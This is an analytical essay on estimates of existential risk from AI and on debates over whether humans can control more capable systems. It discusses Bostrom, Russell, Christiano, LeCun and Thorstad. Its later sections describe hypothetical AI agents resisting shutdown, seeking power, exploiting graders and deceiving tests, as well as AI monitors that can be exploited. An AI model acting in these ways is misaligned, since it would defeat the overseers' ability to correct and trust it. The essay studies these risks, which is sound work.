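The argument changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm their views on a question whose answer nobody would check for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

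The experts were not a neutral sample of their fields either. According to readers of the full report, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. There were only about 30 AI experts, so their median is uncertain. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49–10% for it, and 0.10–0.75% for the superforecasters' median.

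Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, so for distant questions the institute paid people according to how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, on the theory that people who are good at this are also more accurate. Those who did it best gave lower risks. The median for extinction was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. But the superforecasters scored better only because they were good at predicting one another, as Hadshar points out. They are a small group who often talk, so their better scores are weak evidence that they know more about AI.

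Some of the short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

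The researchers surveyed in 2023 made the same kind of mistake. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, but AI systems were doing so within three.

The tournament data don't show that the experts' higher risk estimates deserve more trust. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, because both also misjudged other subjects, such as the price of green hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that projected current trends forward. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between a person's short-range accuracy and their estimate of any long-run risk.

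Still, the failure on AI matters because some superforecasters based their low risk estimates on doubts that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. After the tournament, the institute asked a subset of participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Faster progress would therefore raise both groups' estimates without closing the gap between them.

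### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were worried about AI and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked on video calls, and the typical sceptic put in 80 hours. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

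Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The two sides also gave similar chances that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the sceptics expected the world to go on changing slowly. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

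The two sides nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Part of their dispute about the danger of AI is therefore about timing, which still matters to a government deciding what to do this decade.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would close the gap between the two groups by only about 5% on average. No single test result can settle their disagreement about what evidence to trust. The sceptics wanted demonstrations and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps,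 to which the worried group gave more weight.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. The answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn a badly behaved AI off. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

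The people least worried also knew least about AI safety research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that teaching the basic concepts would help. This may be true, but the causation could run the other way, because people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. The sample was also weak, since only 10% of those contacted responded and most of the safety researchers, who made up about a tenth of respondents, came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

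About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Some people must have agreed with both, so labeling respondents as either concerned or skeptical can mislead. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and that someone should work on it.

### Groups of people who are already interested

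Groups focused on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before a Summit on Existential Security, the organisers surveyed the invited leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

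People who thought the risk was negligible would rarely choose this career or receive an invitation, so the 25% is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The question also did not mention AI. One respondent was thinking mostly of disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and the chance of disempowerment much higher, and added that disempowerment might not be bad. The survey is more useful for showing how much people in the same profession disagree, even when they have read much of the same work.

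Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author, argued for 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both polls. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

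Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. An hour with one persuasive speaker can evidently move a newcomer's estimate more than four months of paid argument moved a tournament participant's, which suggests that newcomers do not hold their estimates firmly.

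Kestin and Soares took their question from the 2023 survey, where the median answer was 5%, but asked respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Their audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and more than two years had passed since the 2023 survey. Any of these differences could explain part of the tenfold gap between the two results.

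### Building a number from its parts

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried in 2021 to derive a probability from an explicit argument. His report considers AI systems that can make plans, understand their situation and beat the best humans at important tasks. He set out six premises about what happens by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

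| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
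| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities are enough to double the total. If the first five become 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the total is 10.4%, though none has moved by more than 12 percentage points. Few people could say with confidence whether they believe something at 40% or at 46%.

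The intermediate products are easy to misuse. Hadshar lists the 14% next to forecasts of AI killing a tenth of humanity, although the fourth premise requires only a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen without any deaths.

The method's main benefit is that critics can say which premise they reject. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner mostly objects to the fifth. He expected many competing AI systems, and thought that they and human institutions would keep a dangerous one in check, much as rival powers restrain a hostile country. Carlsmith replied that competition among humans has not given chimpanzees any control. Lowering only this premise's probability from 40% to 5% would cut the total to 0.6%, and raising it to 80% would increase the total to about 10%.

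Some people who think the risk is high object to the method because multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to give a low result. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast for the Republican nomination, which Donald Trump went on to win. Silver listed six hurdles, gave Trump about a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at 2%.

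The bias can arise because people hesitate to give any premise more than about 90%, and six premises at 90% multiply to only 53%. When estimating a later step, people also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived four hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start. Similarly, if runaway AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, control has turned out to be difficult. Finally, a single chain of premises omits other routes to the same outcome.

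Multiplying probabilities is still valid. If each probability takes account of the earlier steps, splitting an argument into more steps doesn't change the total. Not splitting it can lead to the opposite mistake, as in the 2023 survey, where a specific scenario seemed more likely than the general one that included it. Multiplication can also produce a high estimate of risk. A reader of the institute's study with 22 participants noted that the worried group began its summary by saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Six such things at 65% each would leave an 8% chance of survival.

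The choice of which outcome to break into steps can therefore affect the estimate more than the evidence for any step. Carlsmith's calculation helps locate where two people disagree, but it is a poor reason to prefer an estimate of 5% over one of 10%, or even over one of 1%.

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They think a government should trust a forecast if it has at least one of three kinds of support, and that these forecasts have none.

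A reference class is a set of similar past cases, such as the millions of car accidents that let insurers set their prices. Superintelligence has no reference class. Some comparisons have been proposed, such as the fate of large animals after humans arrived, but using them requires assuming much of what is in dispute.

A tested theory can also support a probability estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid that has never struck because they understand orbits. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how advanced AI will behave. However carefully Carlsmith chose his premises, he relied on his own judgement to assign their probabilities.

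Estimates of extinction risk cannot be checked against a track record. Someone who often assigns a 10% chance to election outcomes can be judged by how often those outcomes occur, but extinction can happen only once, if at all. Skill at predicting common events may also not carry over to very rare ones.

Researchers who run forecasting tournaments concede much of this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe tournaments as poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Later results have mostly strengthened the objection. Participants' views did not converge after months of discussion, short-range accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the risk, and in one experiment a change of format shifted answers by a factor of almost a million.

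Even Hinton, whose 10–20% estimate has appeared in headlines around the world, partly agrees. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. This does not mean that he thinks the danger is small.

The political part of the argument is that laws impose burdens on people who may disagree, so governments owe them a justification they can examine. An estimate based on intuition doesn't provide one, even if it happens to be right. This objection is strongest against expensive measures whose only justification is that the risk is, say, 10% rather than 0.1%.

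### How much policy needs a number

Governments often act on expert judgement when past events are too few to give a useful probability. They prepare for wars between countries that have never fought, and they decide how to respond to a new virus before anyone knows how deadly it is. Demanding a tested theory first would rule out most foresight about new technology. But when officials plan for a war or a new virus, they usually also have physical evidence, close precedents, or reasons they can question one by one. Expert judgement is easiest to defend when it comes with such reasons, so a p(doom) given without them is about the least useful form it can take.

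A second reply is that precision may not matter. Estimates by the groups and individuals that Hadshar compares run from 0.0005% to 10%, and some are for slightly different outcomes or dates. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% would be an intolerable risk in almost any other industry. When the tournament's organisers asked where an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers should go, the superforecasters and the experts both gave AI the largest share in each case. The superforecasters did so even though their estimate of the risk was about an eighth of the experts'.

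This reply is strong against someone who says the risk is zero, but it is a much weaker guide to how far governments should go. A range of 0.0005% to 10% spans a factor of 20,000, and a measure that is easily justified at 10% would be absurd at 0.0005%. When the same organisers asked participants to divide $50 billion from scratch, the superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear war ahead of AI. The estimates can support research, testing and preparation, which are worthwhile across most of the range, but they aren't enough on their own to justify banning a technology.

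The third reply is that nobody can avoid estimating. AI Impacts argues that every policy is a bet on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. A government that rushes AI development is betting that the danger is small compared with the benefits, and one that restricts it is betting the reverse. Even LeCun makes a rough estimate. According to Axios, he calls any p(doom) a wild guess but says doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust.

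Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government can look for policies that do reasonably well whether the risk is high or low, instead of betting on one number. That seems right where such policies exist, and the estimates then matter less. Where they don't exist, as with a choice between halting a project and letting it continue, the decision will depend on someone's view of the odds, and it is better for that person to state it openly. AI Impacts, which has spent years collecting these estimates, recommends treating them as rough, and more as a reason for urgent further analysis than as figures to act on directly.

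Anyone who uses these numbers has to check the exact question to know what they measure. For example, the institute asked its continuing panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute at first misreported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after the criticism that readers discussed under *Introducing LEAP*.

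### Estimates that already assume government action

Some forecasts are low partly because the forecasters expect governments to act. Hadshar lists the expectation that regulation will reduce the risk as one of the tournament's arguments for a low estimate, and the expectation that it won't as one of the arguments for a high estimate. In the study with 22 participants, the two sides also disagreed about how well society would respond to the danger.

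Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 2%. The first thinks it would be 20% if governments did nothing and 1% if they regulated well, and is 95% sure they will regulate well. This gives an overall risk of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or just under 2%. The second thinks the risk is 2% whatever governments do. A survey would record the same answer from both, even though the first thinks good regulation would reduce the risk by 19 percentage points and the second thinks it would have no effect.

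The first forecaster's 2% estimate depends on the regulation. If a minister took it to mean that the regulation was unnecessary and cancelled it, the same forecaster would put the risk at 20%.

High estimates can also mislead. The Harvard audience's 60–80% was an estimate of the risk if governments mostly stayed out, and it doesn't show that intervention would work. Someone could expect a 70% risk without regulation and 65% with it, because they think the problem is too hard or that governments would regulate badly.

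A government needs estimates of the risk under each policy it is considering, made by the same person and covering the same period. Christiano's 2023 estimates of takeover risk with and without efforts to prevent it come close, but they combine the efforts of companies and governments, so a government can't tell from them how much a law would add to what companies would do anyway. The large surveys have not collected paired estimates like these.

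## Why humans may fail to control systems more capable than themselves

Many researchers expect trouble from advanced AI, and most of them make some version of the argument that people have never had to control anything much more intelligent than themselves and may not manage it. Geoffrey Hinton usually argues this from everyday experience. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano describe particular ways control could fail, which gives critics more to test.

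### The mother and the baby

In his BBC interview of December 2024, Hinton said he could think of only one case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, and that evolution had "put a lot of work into" it. ZME Science reports that he then told listeners to imagine themselves beside a three-year-old, and said that we would be the three-year-olds. According to Field, in Toronto in November 2026 he compared supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and said the gap could be much greater.

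Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Less intelligent things almost never control more intelligent ones.
2. Babies are an exception because evolution made mothers care about them.
3. AI may become far more intelligent than people, and nobody knows how to make it care about us in that way.
4. So people will probably not be able to control it.

The lack of examples of a less intelligent species controlling a more intelligent one is limited evidence that control is impossible, because there have been few chances for an example to arise. Nothing on Earth has ever been much more intelligent than people, so nobody has tried and failed to control such a thing, and animals rarely try to direct a more intelligent species. In 1900 no powered aeroplane had ever carried a person, which was a good reason to expect powered flight to be difficult but not to call it impossible. Hinton's observation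 mainly shows that nobody should take control for granted, and that anyone who expects humans to keep it should be able to explain how they will.

There are also more examples than he allows. Withers and Burt (2025), in letters the Guardian printed as *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*, suggested coronaviruses, which change how people behave, and slavery and political oppression, which succeed whichever side is more intelligent. Coronaviruses are a weak example because they affect people without steering them towards anything. Oppression is a better one because it shows that weapons and organisation can matter more than intelligence, at least when both sides are human and the difference in intelligence is small.

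Yann LeCun's example is closer to the case of machines more capable than people. In a post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are, and asked why leading smarter machines should feel threatening. Similarly, a patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique still decides whether to have the operation. This works because the patient can ask a second surgeon, the first could lose their licence, and most surgeons don't want to hurt anyone. The surgeon also isn't much better than the patient at persuasion, finance or war. People would need substitutes for all of these conditions to direct a superintelligence, so the example shows what control requires as much as it gives a reason to expect it.

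Institutions are harder to classify. In a 2019 exchange on Facebook, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun pointed out that societies have long used laws to restrain companies and governments, which are more capable than any individual. Russell replied that fossil fuel companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and outmanoeuvred everyone else. Laws have restrained some companies and failed to restrain others. But a company consists of people, who can leak documents or refuse orders, and it makes decisions only about as fast as those people can meet and discuss them.

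Hinton's argument applies only to agents, meaning systems that pursue goals in the world. A tool such as a chess program can beat every human player without threatening anyone, because it has no goals outside the game.

### An argument with mechanisms

The more detailed argument doesn't depend on precedents. It has five premises:

1. Developers will build agents that far exceed people at planning and getting things done.
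2. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
3. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep operating, to keep its goal, and to gain resources and control.
4. Training can't be relied on to remove unwanted goals, because it rewards what looks good to supervisors, who may not understand the work.
5. People will not notice and correct the problem before the agent is too powerful to stop.

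If all five are true, people will probably lose control permanently. The first is a forecast both of progress and of what developers will choose to build. Even the sceptics in the 2023 study of 22 forecasters mostly accepted the forecast of progress for this century. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) thinks it unclear whether a very capable system has to be an agent. He expects companies to build agents anyway, because a system that can carry out a complex plan by itself can replace human labour.

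### Intelligence and goals can come apart

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever.

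Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This definition lets him avoid an old dispute about whether a fully rational being could be wicked. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his pain except pain on future Tuesdays. We may call the man irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute because it is only about which minds are possible, not which ones training will produce. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. That was a sensible guess about machines whose goals programmers write by hand. It is much less obvious for models that learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which a goal like counting sand would be more surprising than human-like values.

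In a September 2026 interview that Ma describes, Hinton said that a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. He said a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that killing them was probably not what they meant.

So greater intelligence should make misunderstandings rarer. But Hinton added that a system much smarter than us might still take control, because "that's the way to get stuff done". Suppose the climate AI understands its instruction perfectly, but notices that governments keep missing their targets and voters keep changing their minds. It could reasonably conclude that emissions would fall faster if it ran the power grid and nobody could overrule it. Everyone might survive and the air might get cleaner, but people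 would have lost control even though the system understood them. Greater intelligence would make this danger worse because the plan would be more likely to work.

A third possibility is that the system knows what its users meant but pursues something else. Many stories about literal-minded genies treat all three possibilities as one, which makes the worry easy to dismiss.

### Why almost any goal could lead to seeking power

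Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. An agent with plans for next year is more likely to fulfil them if it still exists then, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't care about survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goals, because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. Bostrom thinks preserving its goals may matter more to a software agent than survival, since it can copy itself and any one copy may be dispensable.

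Hinton made the same argument in May 2023. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports his worry that systems able to create their own subgoals would quickly find that gaining control is a useful subgoal. They might not need robots or weapons to gain it, because a system that had read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" could persuade people to act on its behalf.

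Russell gives the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Let the coffee be worth 1, let p be the chance of being switched off, and let c be the reward the robot loses by pressing the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 1 − p on average, and pressing it is worth 1 − c, so the robot presses whenever p is greater than c. In Russell's example c is zero, so the robot presses the button if there is any chance of being switched off, however small, even though it has no fear, hatred or wish to dominate.

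Most of the disagreement is about c. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had just written an article with LeCun called "Don't Fear the Terminator", replied that attacking people is a risky way to get coffee, because they fight back. He added that an all-powerful robot would have many other ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around its switch. Russell answered that we also want to avoid a machine nobody can switch off. His answer seems right, and it shows why the worry doesn't depend on robots choosing violence. But Russell's example doesn't show how often real systems will face choices like the robot's.

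Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complains in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody in the debate realised they should have been discussing how probable power-seeking is. In 2021, he and his colleagues published a theorem on that question, based on a counting argument. Suppose an agent could end up in one of six situations, one of which is being switched off. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the six, it will prefer to stay on five times out of six.

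In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such counts predict much, because real values aren't drawn at random. There are far more ways to harm an old lady at a road crossing than to help her across, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also proposes replacing the "off" state with a vast network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The same counting argument would then imply that most agents choose to count sheep forever, so either the danger has an easy fix or counting situations is a poor guide to behaviour.

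Thorstad's more important objection is that writers often fail to distinguish claims of very different strength. Power may be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it, and an agent may pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The takeover argument works only if agents care so little about anything else that they would accept a catastrophe in exchange for power.

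Tarsney defends part of the argument. He assumes that all we know about an agent's final goals is that it has some and pursues them efficiently, and proves that such agents tend to choose more power over less. But he also proves that many options can't be ranked by power, because different agents want different kinds of it. In one of his examples, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With four possible outcomes, its chances of getting one it likes are as follows:

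| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

An easily pleased agent chooses to rule out an outcome, while a fussy agent chooses to make one more likely. If we don't know which kind we have built, we can't predict what it will do from the claim that it will seek power.

The uncertainty shrinks when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can bring about the one it prefers most. Tarsney concludes that convergence would predict a good deal about an AI with that opportunity, but relatively little about one with many rivals, as even the most powerful people have now. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, against Carlsmith, that competing systems would keep a dangerous one in check. If Aschenbrenner is right, agents may still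 have reasons to seek power, but seeking all of it would usually be a bad plan.

A more recent defence, *The Veto Variable* (2026), tries to avoid assumptions about how goals are distributed. It treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to that system whatever its goal, but concedes that this yields only "an incentive, not a prediction". The theory gives developers a good reason to look for power-seeking, but doesn't show how strong the tendency will be in the systems they train.

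### Grading work that the grader does not understand

The argument therefore depends heavily on training. Field reports that Christiano helped invent training on people's ratings, and that he and Hinton now call this method a temporary band-aid, because a system that produces answers people like is not necessarily pursuing the goals they intended.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, and on 20 of them the grader scores a convincing but wrong answer above an honest one. An honest model and a model that does whatever scores best would behave identically on the other 980, but on these 20, training favours the score-seeker. If the grader penalises some of the cheating, the model may learn to stop, or it may learn to cheat where the grader won't notice. Christiano worries that this process could produce agents that undermine human control, and hide that they have done so, to get whatever training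 has taught them to seek.

Small versions of the problem are easy to find. In one experiment that Thorstad mentions, developers rewarded a simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and the agent put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. That mistake is obvious, but a supervisor might miss its equivalent in a thousand pages of unfamiliar engineering.

Systems can also learn the wrong goal even when their behavior is graded accurately. Another agent learned to open chests with keys. Because success had always involved collecting keys, the agent came to pursue collecting keys as a goal too. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

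People can sometimes supervise systems more capable than themselves, because checking work is often much easier than doing it. People who could never have found a proof can have a computer check every step, and people who can't design a bridge can test one by loading it with lorries. Supervision is harder when the quality of the work becomes clear only after years, or when supervisors have to rely on the honesty of an explanation they can't follow. Advice on how to run a country and plans for training the next generation of AI have both problems.

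Deception would make checking even harder. An employee who plans to betray a company has reason to behave well until they are trusted with access to its money, and an AI with unwanted goals would have the same reason to pass its tests. If honest and deceptive systems both pass every time, developers can't use the results to tell them apart. They would have to find situations in which the two behave differently, or find ways to examine what is happening inside the model.

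This part of the argument seems stronger than the claims about all possible minds, because it describes something developers actually do. But the fact that a system cheats doesn't show that it would try to take control. A system that pursues high scores may have no other goals. Defenders answer that a capable enough system of this kind would have a reason to secure the machinery that produces its scores and to stop people from changing it. Whether training creates goals that reach beyond the task in this way is one of the main open questions in the subject.

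### Less time to notice mistakes

Developers could find and fix many of these faults if they had enough time. LeCun argued this in 2019, noting that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. Engineers learned from the accidents, and travel became safer.

With AI, that time could shrink. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that within six months of fully automating AI research, developers could make more progress in methods than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be roughly twenty times the earlier average pace. If a safety team needed three months to understand a hidden fault, methods would advance in that time by about as much as they previously had in five years, and the model the team had studied would be long out of date. Later models might have inherited the fault, since earlier ones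 would have helped to design and test them.

Learning from mistakes also requires that people survive them and are still able to correct them. After an airliner crashes, investigators can still ground the rest of the fleet. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton said of AI in an interview that Constantin quotes.

Faster research is not inherently bad for safety, because the same automated researchers could work on alignment. The risk depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as other research, and it may not. A company can easily measure whether a new model writes better software, and reward its AI researchers accordingly, but it has no equally good measure of whether a model's goals are right. Christiano calls his own forecast extremely uncertain, and if computing power or slow experiments limited the acceleration, there would be much more time.

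### LeCun's reply: developers choose the goals

LeCun thinks all this confuses intelligence with motives that people happen to have. He and Zador wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. In his view, humans want to dominate because they evolved in social groups with hierarchies, whereas orangutans are clever but solitary and show no such behaviour. He argues that a machine would have the drives its designers gave it, and that they have no reason to include a drive to dominate.

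He also argues that the coffee robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can switch it off. A designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid", he says, to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, just as nobody builds a car without brakes. If the safeguards proved inadequate, engineers could add more. They could also change the machine's objective directly, while parents and lawmakers have to rely on lessons and punishments. If everything else failed, a clever machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, in the same way that a virus with no intelligence can kill a person.

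LeCun has since proposed a design based on these ideas, which he calls objective-driven AI. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within built-in limits. These limits would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules such as "Don't run people over". This is better than training a model to behave well and hoping that the training worked, because the limits would be part of the mechanism that selects the system's actions.

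Defenders of the control argument can accept most of what LeCun says about dominance, since Russell's robot example doesn't depend on a wish to dominate. They mainly dispute that designers know how to write the right goals and limits. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the 2019 exchange, said there were too many exceptions to add each one to an objective, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough. "Don't run people over" is a workable rule because a car can detect a pedestrian, but nobody has an equally clear test for empathy.

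*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* raises this objection to an earlier version of the design, which included a hard-wired drive that makes the system feel "good" when it perceives joy in nearby humans. A system with this drive might help people flourish, but it might equally learn to drug them or make them smile for its cameras. The drives meant to limit the system would then need limits of their own, and the designer would again have to specify everything people care about.

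In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that people can correct a bad objective, saying that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell replied that the company had nevertheless put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. LeCun's example is reassuring about software that doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't settle what would happen with an agent that understood the planned change and had a reason to prevent it, which is the case Bostrom describes.

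Yoshua Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. That difference probably explains part, but not all, of their disagreement. LeCun also said that nobody yet had a good design for an autonomous machine, so they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Developers have since built autonomous agents, mostly by training language models with reinforcement learning instead of using LeCun's design. Even if his design would be safe, it can't protect people from systems that others build differently.

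### Training may make good behaviour the simpler outcome

Thorstad's reply is about existing systems. Russell imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours in order to run more experiments. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. A model that has learned from most of what people have written already has the context that makes the plan absurd.

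He makes a similar point about agents that learn the wrong goal. The key-collecting agent was trained in one small world, where collecting keys and opening chests were hard to tell apart as goals. A system trained on a vast range of situations has far more evidence about which goal its developers meant. Like people, it should become less likely to mistake a means for an end as it gains experience.

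A further argument is that good behaviour may be easier to learn than scheming. A helpful model only has to do what the human examples suggest, while a scheming model has to understand what its developers want, keep a different aim, work out when they are watching, and never give itself away. If training tends to find the simpler solution, it should usually produce a helpful model. Bostrom acknowledged that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model copies humans much less closely, but it might still inherit some of those motives.

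This is probably the most important objection to the control argument, because it makes a claim about the minds developers actually build instead of speculating about all possible minds. It also suggests that Bostrom's examples, such as the AI that counts sand, are poor guides to current systems.

Defenders reply that a model can know what is right without caring about it. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise the morally acceptable response, but a scheming model could do that too. Defenders also point out that after a model has learned from human writing, developers train it to succeed at difficult tasks, and graders' mistakes at this stage can reward cheating. Tarsney notes an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that agents built around language models are easier to align than those trained by reward. Frontier developers now combine the two methods, so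 this argument and the concern about rewarding cheating may both apply to the same system.

The two sides therefore disagree about how much of what a model learned from people remains after heavy training for reward. If most of it remains, Thorstad's optimism is reasonable. If later training merely teaches the model to use its understanding of people to get higher scores, a better grasp of morality would also make it better at deceiving people. Experiments on real models can help answer this question, which philosophy can't settle.

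### Letting AI supervise AI

If people can't understand an AI's work, perhaps another AI can check it. LeCun argued in 2019 that if people can build an AI clever enough to foil their attempts to set its goals, they can build an equally clever AI to set those goals. He also expected that a machine designed only to stop a dangerous AI would always win if the two had similar computing power, because specialized systems beat general ones.

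Using one AI system to check another is more promising than it may sound, because the checker doesn't have to be better than the other system at everything. It can read every step of the other system's work, run that system thousands of times under different conditions and look for inconsistencies. A human manager can't do any of this with an employee. The checker might also be a somewhat weaker model that people have better reasons to trust.

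An AI that supervises another AI also needs to be checked. LeCun compared such a supervisor to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs in which one makes images and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the image-making program ends up repeating a single output that passes as real. Similarly, an AI supervisor with fixed weaknesses could train the system it supervises to exploit them.

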